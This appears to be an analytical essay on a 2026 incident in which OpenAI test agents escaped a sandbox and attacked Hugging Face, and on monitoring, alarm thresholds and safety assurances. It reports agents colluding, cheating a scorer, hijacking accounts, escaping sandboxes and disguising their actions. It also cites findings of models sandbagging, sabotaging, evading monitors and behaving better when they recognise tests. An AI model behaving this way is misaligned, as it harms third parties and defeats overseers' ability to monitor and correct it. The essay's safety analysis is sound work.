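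OpenAI was slow to suspect that it had caused the attack. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

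METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents. About 1,200 of them, all meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI had never built such a check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could get past the check.

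METR's study contains little about the missed warnings. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded both the earlier incidents in training and its own investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI's report covers the warnings but includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. OpenAI's staff are best placed to explain that reasoning, and in October the company dismissed some of those who had worked on the investigation.

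### Who saw the warnings, and who could act

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the full extent of the probing in May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered it months later. He told Reuters that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who checked the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to find a way into the servers, but they found no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. Its August report mentions only that an agent used someone else's login that day to look for a file.

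OpenAI would have needed to monitor its training runs more closely to catch the probing at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This is a large but not prohibitive expense for a lab.

The team that saw agents on the internet in late May had much more evidence. Metz and Stone, of Bloomberg, took OpenAI's account to mean that the company knew by then that its models were exploiting a software flaw to get online. But OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether its members told anyone who could have stopped the training.

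Stopping would have meant at least interrupting a training run, but waiting also did harm. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the runs that produced the main model behind the attack. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was in use. By then the fault was partly in the model, so repairing the service could not remove it.

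The on-call staff who answered the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They still advised letting the test run. Stopping it would probably have caused little disruption, since OpenAI could have repeated the test later, although this might have delayed a release that depended on the results. OpenAI has not explained the advice. The staff may have thought the hacking showed that the test was working as intended, since it was a hacking test.

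On 5 July OpenAI's responders took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used and cancelled their access. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had traced eight days earlier, or understand why the messages mattered. Similarly, NASA's senior managers did not know the recent history of the O-rings before Challenger's last launch. OpenAI's responders repaired the service, but the agents found another way out within a day of the tests resuming. A longer halt, until someone had explained why the agents attacked the service, would have delayed the cybersecurity tests and perhaps a release.

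OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that not everyone knew these things in June.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used the stronger "should have". It also conceded there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

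### The two employees' emails

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

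Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worries, but were less clear about whether they had also seen the executives' reply. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, whom the Times did not name because they weren't allowed to speak publicly. Two employees, also unnamed, said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. The article does not date the emails or name the executives who replied.

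Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognized "a need to move faster". In his published remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees. The reporters disclosed that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

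OpenAI's own account supports the employees on the main point. The company had programs that checked its models' chain of thought for signs of trouble, but they were not running on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, because it thought those carried the highest risk. That was a defensible way to divide limited computing power, but the two employees seem to have questioned this kind of judgment.

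Four other unnamed sources described the same gap to Reuters, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. They said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The system that ran the evaluations was not monitored by default.

The executives who received the emails presumably had the authority to order more monitoring, though the on-call staff in June may not have. The extra monitoring would have used computing power and perhaps delayed a release. OpenAI gave up more than that after the breach, when it added new monitoring and paused some of its training for two weeks.

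### How much of this is hindsight

The warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If most of them had no serious consequences, an engineer in May had some reason to expect the same again. Nobody has published a count of comparable warnings at OpenAI, so outsiders cannot say how unusual these were.

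A warning can be worth acting on even if most warnings like it are false alarms. Suppose that investigating one properly delays work by a day, and that a breach delays it by 14 days, the length of OpenAI's later pause. Investigating every warning then saves time overall if more than one in 14 investigations prevents a breach. The real threshold is probably lower, because this calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and because stopping a single test is less disruptive than stopping training for a day.

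The staff could also have seen that something was wrong without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was willing to test its models without their usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to hold them. By late May, one of its teams had watched agents get out through a service that the tests also relied on, which weakened the reason for switching off the safeguards. Carrying on after that resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, although OpenAI's reports do not show anyone formally accepting the risk, as NASA's engineers did.

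The warnings were also much stronger when combined. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff saw the message board in June, and responders saw a takeover in July, all involving the same service. A person who knew all three facts on 6 July would have had good grounds to keep the tests off. This criticism depends least on hindsight, because all three facts were available inside OpenAI before the tests resumed.

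The charge applies more strongly to Wiedermann-Moeller's claim that catching the May probing could have prevented the breach. The claim may be true, but OpenAI might just as easily have cancelled two stolen logins and carried on, as it carried on after later and clearer signals.

OpenAI did stop work over other warnings. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Staff paused access to it, then added tests and monitoring before restoring some access. Internal use was one of the areas where OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring, which suggests that its response depended partly on what it was already monitoring.

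### Running new monitors on old records

OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It bases this on a retrospective test, in which it ran new monitors on records of the agents' reasoning and actions.

A replay can prove that the records contained enough evidence to raise an alarm. This matters because if the agents' reasoning had looked innocent, no monitor that relied on it would have helped. But the test was easier than a real one because OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how they would do against a different kind.

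The company did not publish a false-alarm rate with the claim. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 20,000 harmless agents, staff would have to handle 20 false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggers a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule could be very valuable, but staff will find it hard to follow if it often interrupts good work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that similar checks in its products will sometimes stop legitimate tasks.

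A replay also cannot show how people would have responded. On-call staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. An alarm one day before the breach would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

Agents might also behave differently if they knew about a monitor. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors read. A future model might try harder to hide from the monitors themselves.

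OpenAI makes a second claim of this kind in *Path to Astra*, saying it believes the safeguards in its commercial products at the time would have prevented the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI had deliberately switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Any future test with the same aim will need protection that works without them.

Events in September were a harder test of OpenAI's monitoring than any replay. The Times reported that the company's latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other cases of unauthorized access that nobody had detected. The article does not make clear which monitors were running in those cases, so they don't refute the August claim, but they do show that OpenAI was still missing some escapes.

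### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other labs had similar failures. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The Times reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had escaped their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

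OpenAI has the largest known number of such cases, about a dozen by the Times's count. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blamed very bad security and careless training, but thought its competitors were not much better. The count also depends on how hard people look, so a company that investigates less or attracts fewer outside investigators will appear to have a better record. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned of their agents' part in an attack on RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it.

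Neither Sabin nor the Times describes what staff at the other three companies had noticed beforehand, so there is no basis yet for saying that OpenAI ignored more warnings than the others did. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. If the logs included harmless incidents, they would also begin to show how often no harm follows a warning like the one in May.

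## Reasonable paranoia as a working habit

On 27 September 2026 a member of OpenAI's agent security team who posts as Joe (@joedaroo) published an essay in a personal capacity. A Japanese news report described it as calling for a culture of reasonable paranoia at AI labs. A week earlier, according to Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI's most advanced model had got out of its sandbox again, and the company had paused it.

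Reasonable paranoia means assuming that safeguards may already be failing and looking for evidence of it, with more effort when the potential harm is greater. David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who left OpenAI after more than three years, thinks the company does nearly the opposite. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, which effectively guarantees failures. He was criticizing iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems in stages and correcting what goes wrong. This is a sensible way to learn from small, reversible mistakes, but a lab that relies on it has to be sure that none of its mistakes will be large and permanent.

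### Where the idea comes from

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the attitude in his essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend once opened an ant farm and found no ants, only a card for ordering them from the company by mail. The friend was surprised that anyone would post live ants. Schneier was more interested that the company would post them to any address he wrote on the card. Engineers mostly think about how to make things work, and he wanted security engineers to think about how someone could make them fail.

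Schneier had warned a decade earlier that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. A designer's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. An ordinarily paranoid person imagines attacks and blocks them one at a time. Someone with a security mindset looks for the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and tries to need fewer of them. For example, ordinarily paranoid engineers would add more protections around a website's file of user passwords. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the site can use to check logins but a thief cannot easily turn back into the original, so users are much safer even if the file is stolen.

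The same distinction applies to sandboxes. The Stack reports on a talk by Bhardwaj, who developed a sandbox for AI agents before joining OpenAI. The simplest setup lets a model run commands directly on the host computer, where a capable program could attack the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container restricts the program's view of the machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel, so the container is safe only if that kernel has no flaw the program can exploit.

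Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding its compromised server in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Patching faster would be ordinary paranoia, which labs need. Running each agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel means engineers no longer have to trust a shared kernel, although they then have to trust the software that runs the virtual machine.

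Industrial safety has a related idea called chronic unease. The psychologist James Reason, who studied organizational accidents, wrote in 1997 that safety requires it. Chronic unease is close to the preoccupation with failure found in high-reliability organizations. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (2014), by Laura Fruhen, Rhona Flin and Rob McLeod, divides it into vigilance, a tendency to worry, pessimism, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine how things could go wrong. The paper does not show that uneasy managers have fewer accidents.

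AI labs need the traditions of both industrial safety, which deals with machines that fail by accident, and computer security, which deals with intruders who search for gaps, usually from outside. OpenAI's agents searched for gaps as persistently as intruders, but they did it on the company's own computers, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### Looking for the failure

A bakery manager who wants to know whether staff unplug the slicer before clearing it could ask them, and they would probably say yes. A more paranoid manager would assume that they don't and look for wooden spoons nicked by the moving blade. Staff at a lab can do the same with a sandbox by supposing that an agent got out last week, working out what traces it would have left, and checking the network logs and account records for them.

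Staff can also stage a harmless escape to see whether anyone notices. A silent monitor may mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is off. If an engineer had staged an escape during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in June, they would have found that the programs that read the models' chain of thought were not running. OpenAI has since automated part of this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes how AI models now search the company's systems for possible attack routes, which helps security teams test whether existing controls work.

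A surprise is useful because it shows that the staff misunderstood the system somewhere, which puts their other predictions in doubt too. After an outage, paranoid staff ask what else must be true if agents could cause it, as well as how to get the service running again. Green writes that by 19 July, two weeks after the outage, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters and were reading secret credentials.

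Near misses deserve investigation for the same reason, but there can be a great many. Mowshowitz, citing Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents between them. OpenAI started by notifying the organizations whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted. That is the right order for warning victims but a poor way to choose which near misses to study, since a near miss by definition did little harm. A lab could also investigate a random sample of incidents. If 1% of its incidents reveal a serious fault, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

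OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to check its understanding of the Hugging Face breach. It could also do this for a few near misses each year.

Before a launch, someone should have the job of arguing against it. Bruce Schneier has pointed out that anyone can create a cipher they can't break themselves, which is a reason to choose a person who did not build the safeguards. This person also needs time to attack the safeguards and the right to a written answer from the launch team, or colleagues will treat the dissent as a formality.

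Staff should decide in advance what would change the plan. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgment it made at the start of the test about the model's intent. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports Alabi's view that each change during a long task should prompt a new decision about which tools the model may use and whether it should continue.

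Layers of protection need such a plan too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a defence that combines model alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Each layer is supposed to catch what the others miss, but OpenAI had switched some safeguards off for the July tests. A rule written beforehand could have ended the test or switched the safeguards back on as soon as any agent got out.

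This kind of paranoia is reasonable because evidence can end it. An engineer who asks for the network logs, finds nothing suspicious and goes back to work is being careful, while one who takes clean logs as proof that the agents are hiding well can never be satisfied. The distinction is harder to draw with AI, because some of the agents in July did disguise what they were doing. The solution is to use a check that would give a different result if an agent were hiding something, such as comparing its account of its actions with logs on a machine it cannot reach.

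### When a pause is worth its cost

How much caution is proportionate depends on what is at stake. Suppose a pause causes a loss *C* but prevents a loss *L* if the danger is real, and let *p* be the probability that it is. Carrying on has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so pausing is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

If a pause costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking when the chance that the warning is real exceeds 1%. An engineer who is 95% sure that a warning is nothing should still want the pause, because the remaining 5% is five times that threshold.

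This assumes that the pause would certainly prevent the loss. If it would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. Cheaper responses have lower thresholds. A $100,000 check of the logs that would prevent the same loss is worth doing at a probability of one in 10,000. So the right response to a weak alarm is usually to look more closely before stopping work.

A company may also set its threshold too high because it doesn't pay for all the damage. If it would pay only $100 million of the $1 billion loss, its own threshold is 10%, while the threshold for everyone together is still 1%. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Such liability would bring the two thresholds closer together.

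Competition also makes pauses look harder to justify. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But putting security off has its own drawbacks. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter.

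### Why most good alarms look mistaken

Suppose staff raise 20 independent alarms in a year, each with a 5% chance of being real. On average, one is real. The chance that none is real is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

At the costs above, pausing for all 20 alarms would cost $200 million and prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. Pausing would clearly be the right policy, even though in more than a third of such years the company would spend the $200 million and find no danger. If it ignored every alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one disaster.

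So about 19 of the 20 people who were right to speak will seem to have been wrong. Even the twentieth may get little credit, because a successful pause leaves no disaster to point to. A manager who judges staff by how often their alarms come true will teach them to wait until they are more likely right than wrong. If a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify an alarm, they will be waiting for a chance 50 times as high. It is fairer to ask whether the alarm made sense given what the person knew at the time, which is roughly how the Navy treats a sailor who stops flight operations.

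A long run of false alarms should still lower a manager's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real. If each alarm had a 5% chance of being real, 59 in a row would all be false slightly less than 5% of the time, so a run that long would give the manager good grounds to think 5% is too high. After 20 false alarms, it would be far too early to conclude that. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *AI #194* about people who warn that AI could transform the world in 2027. If nothing of the kind happens, he thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

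In practice, alarms are often not independent, because several people may have noticed the same hole, as at OpenAI between May and July. In the extreme case, all 20 alarms have one cause, so there is a 95% chance that all are false and a 5% chance that all are real. The expected number of real alarms is the same, but long quiet periods are much more common and less reassuring.

### Too many alarms

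People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no clinical response. It had received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years. In *The Drinking Bird at the Nuclear Plant*, Vaughn draws on 20 years of writing security policies to argue that users will turn off an AI tool's approval prompts because the prompts are tedious. That is one person's experience, but it fits the hospital figures.

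A more sensitive monitor can make a lab less safe. If a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and staff investigate every alarm, they will find 90% of those actions. If a monitor catches 99% but raises so many false alarms that staff investigate only half of all alarms, they will find fewer than 50%.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's AI models assess almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, while people still make the high-impact decisions. This saves analysts' attention, but a model that sorts alerts may have the same blind spots as the model that caused them. Airports have a similar problem with bored screeners, so they occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray pictures. A lab could add known dangerous cases to the stream of alerts and count how many reach a human analyst.

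It also helps if false alarms cause little disruption. For long-running tasks, OpenAI has a monitor that checks everything a model has done so far and can pause the session. The user then examines the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity. The pause only helps if users examine the work before resuming, and Vaughn would expect many of them not to.

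Frequent pauses could also bring a lab's work to a near halt. If each of the 20 alarms stopped work for two weeks, one after another, the lab would lose 280 days of the year. The cost of a pause would then no longer be a fixed $10 million, because the twentieth would cost far more than the first. If a one-day check of each alarm could clear 15 of the false ones, the lab would spend 20 days on checks and 70 on pauses for the other five, a total of 90 days. That is still a lot, and the approach depends on the check never clearing a real danger.

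### Losses nobody can price

Calculating the threshold requires a figure for *L*, and nobody knows what a serious AI accident would cost, but a range can still settle some cases. If the loss could be anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion, the threshold for a $10 million pause is between 10% and 0.01%. Someone who thinks an accident is 15% likely should pause wherever the loss falls in that range. People have to argue about the size of the loss only when the probability is between 0.01% and 10%.

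The formula breaks down when the feared loss is human extinction. Any number large enough to represent extinction pushes the threshold so close to zero that the faintest worry would justify stopping everything. But a pause may also carry some risk of extinction, for example if a less careful rival takes the lead, so the comparison has to include both risks. Their probabilities are mostly guesswork, so a plain rule about when to stop will probably work better than a calculation.

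### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Some people suspect that AI companies play up the dangers of their products for their own purposes. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls the labs "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

Experts also disagree about what this year's incidents mean. AI as Normal Technology reports that cybersecurity practitioners mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions, while people in AI safety mostly see a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. The essay argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

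This disagreement matters a great deal for forecasts but much less for daily work. If OpenAI was simply negligent, its staff have just as much reason to check whether the monitors are running. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" but also said that labs would have to shut down if their experiments had become unsafe. Even by that standard, someone has to check whether the experiments are safe.

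Particular fears can still be exaggerated, and the threshold is useless to someone who rates every worry 5% likely. Staff can correct for this by writing down their estimates and comparing them with what investigators later find. If only one in 200 of a person's 5% alarms turns out to be real, colleagues can reasonably treat the next one as closer to 0.5%. If *L* is $1 billion, a 0.5% chance would still justify checking the logs.

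### When suspicion turns on colleagues

Paranoia about systems can become paranoia about people, though some caution about insiders is justified. In October 2026 federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, though no court has convicted him. The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with the matter, also reports that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One weakness they described was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects.

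Employees who follow the advice in this section can look like spies, because they read logs from other people's projects, ask other teams how their safeguards work and keep copies of odd results. If leak investigators treat this behavior as suspicious, staff will learn to stop looking for problems.

Rules that apply to everyone do less damage, because a lab can require two people to approve any copying of a model without accusing either of them. Restricting who can read what is harder to get right, because it would limit what a spy could learn but could also keep staff from connecting related warnings. At OpenAI, it would have made one person even less likely to see all three warnings before the breach. A lab that restricts access for most of its staff would need to give a few people broad access to its incident records and the job of looking for connections between them.

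## What an assurance of safety can and cannot show

When an engineer questions a safeguard, managers usually answer with a safety assurance, which is a claim, presented with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA's managers had one for the space shuttle, putting the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report on the Challenger accident, that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

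### Where the two estimates came from

The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle carried one, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

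He found a similar spread for the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. It is useful to ask each person what their estimate is based on, but pointless to average the estimates. The managers could offer little basis for theirs. By the end of the programme, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68.

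Feynman also noticed that NASA maintained its assurances of safety by changing the definition of failure. America's aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that flying with cracked blades might be safe, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he wanted to know how anyone could be sure.

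### How much a clean record proves

As with the 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last one, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, if each use has the same probability *p* of failing and one failure does not affect the next. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

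*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than one in twenty.

For NASA's 24 safe flights, the upper limit on the chance of failure is about 12% per flight. To support a chance of 1 in 100,000 from flight records alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 successes in a row.

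The same calculation applies to an AI agent. If a lab runs an agent 300 times and sees no dangerous action, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If customers then use the agent 10,000 times a day, they could see up to 100 dangerous actions a day. The real number may well be zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to establish that. The lab would need 30,000 runs without a dangerous action to lower that limit to one a day.

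This is the best case because it assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks tried ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the lab has only 30 results and the limit rises to 10%. Staff may also fix a fault that appears in one of the 300 runs, rerun that case and report 300 passes. Even if the fix is good, it produced a slightly different system, which has passed only one run.

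### Safeguards that fail together

Labs use more than one safeguard, and two mediocre ones can look excellent when their combined failure rate is calculated. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or once in 10,000.

Suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss. Those shared misses happen 1/10 × 1/100 of the time, or once in 1,000. The remaining misses coincide less than once in 10,000. So a fairly small overlap makes joint failure about eleven times as common as it would be if the monitors failed independently. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot would barely help, because the shared misses would get past all three.

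The space shuttle had good and bad examples of guarding against several parts failing together. Its four main computers ran the same program and voted, so if one broke, the others could overrule it. But an error in the program would have affected all four, which is partly why NASA carried a fifth computer with software from a different company. NASA was less careful with some temperature sensors. Feynman found that it was still using them 18 months after they began to fail, when two failed at the same time and it had to call off a launch.

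OpenAI's monitoring system has three layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and its use of tools, and investigative agents read the full transcript. The reviewers and investigators both depend partly on the text a model writes, so both might miss intentions that the model leaves out. The probes are more valuable than another reader of the same transcript would be because they use different evidence.

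The system has had at least one success outside a replay. In September, when a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But OpenAI can't calculate a miss rate from this success without also knowing how many escapes its monitors failed to detect.

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants labs to copy the redundant protections of nuclear plants and busy airports. That is good advice as long as the extra protections fail for different reasons.

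### What is different about an AI model

NASA at least flew much the same shuttle each time. AI labs replace their models within months, and a new model may not keep the old one's good behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new version was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's tests worked in this case because staff ran them again instead of relying on the earlier results.

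Tests also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI paused internal use of the long-task model after it failed in ways that the company acknowledged its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. More runs of those evaluations would have lowered the calculated upper limit on the failure rate without revealing the problem.

Unlike a shuttle, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. The most careful early study of this came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour before acting,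 then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training.

The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, but the models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning to either mention a test or leave it out, then let the models continue. Covert actions became less common when the models thought they were in a test and more common when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

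The study's situations were artificial and designed to tempt the models, so 13% and 0.4% are not estimates of how often this happens in everyday use. A model may also recognize a test without writing that down, in which case the researchers would have undercounted. o3 is also an old model now. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but not how large it is in the models labs use today.

Even so, it changes the upper limit. Suppose a model recognizes 240 of 300 test runs and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere. Only the other 60 runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit rises from 1% to 5%. If the model recognizes all 300, the tests set no upper limit.

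### Why Astra was harder to monitor

Schoen and colleagues could study this because o3's suspicions appeared in readable English. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller model card, which called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

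In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company had seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. The findings show what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring, but they don't establish that it tries to hide anything in normal work.

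They do make some of OpenAI's reassuring figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. The flag count alone therefore can't show whether Astra improved on Sol. But a monitor that also looks at actions would be less affected by this problem, and OpenAI's other alignment tests favoured Astra too, so some of the improvement is probably real.

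Outside experts worried more about future models than about Astra itself. Astra uses a looped design, which runs a model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

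OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first such level centre on monitorability. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

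### Safety cases, and one that became paperwork

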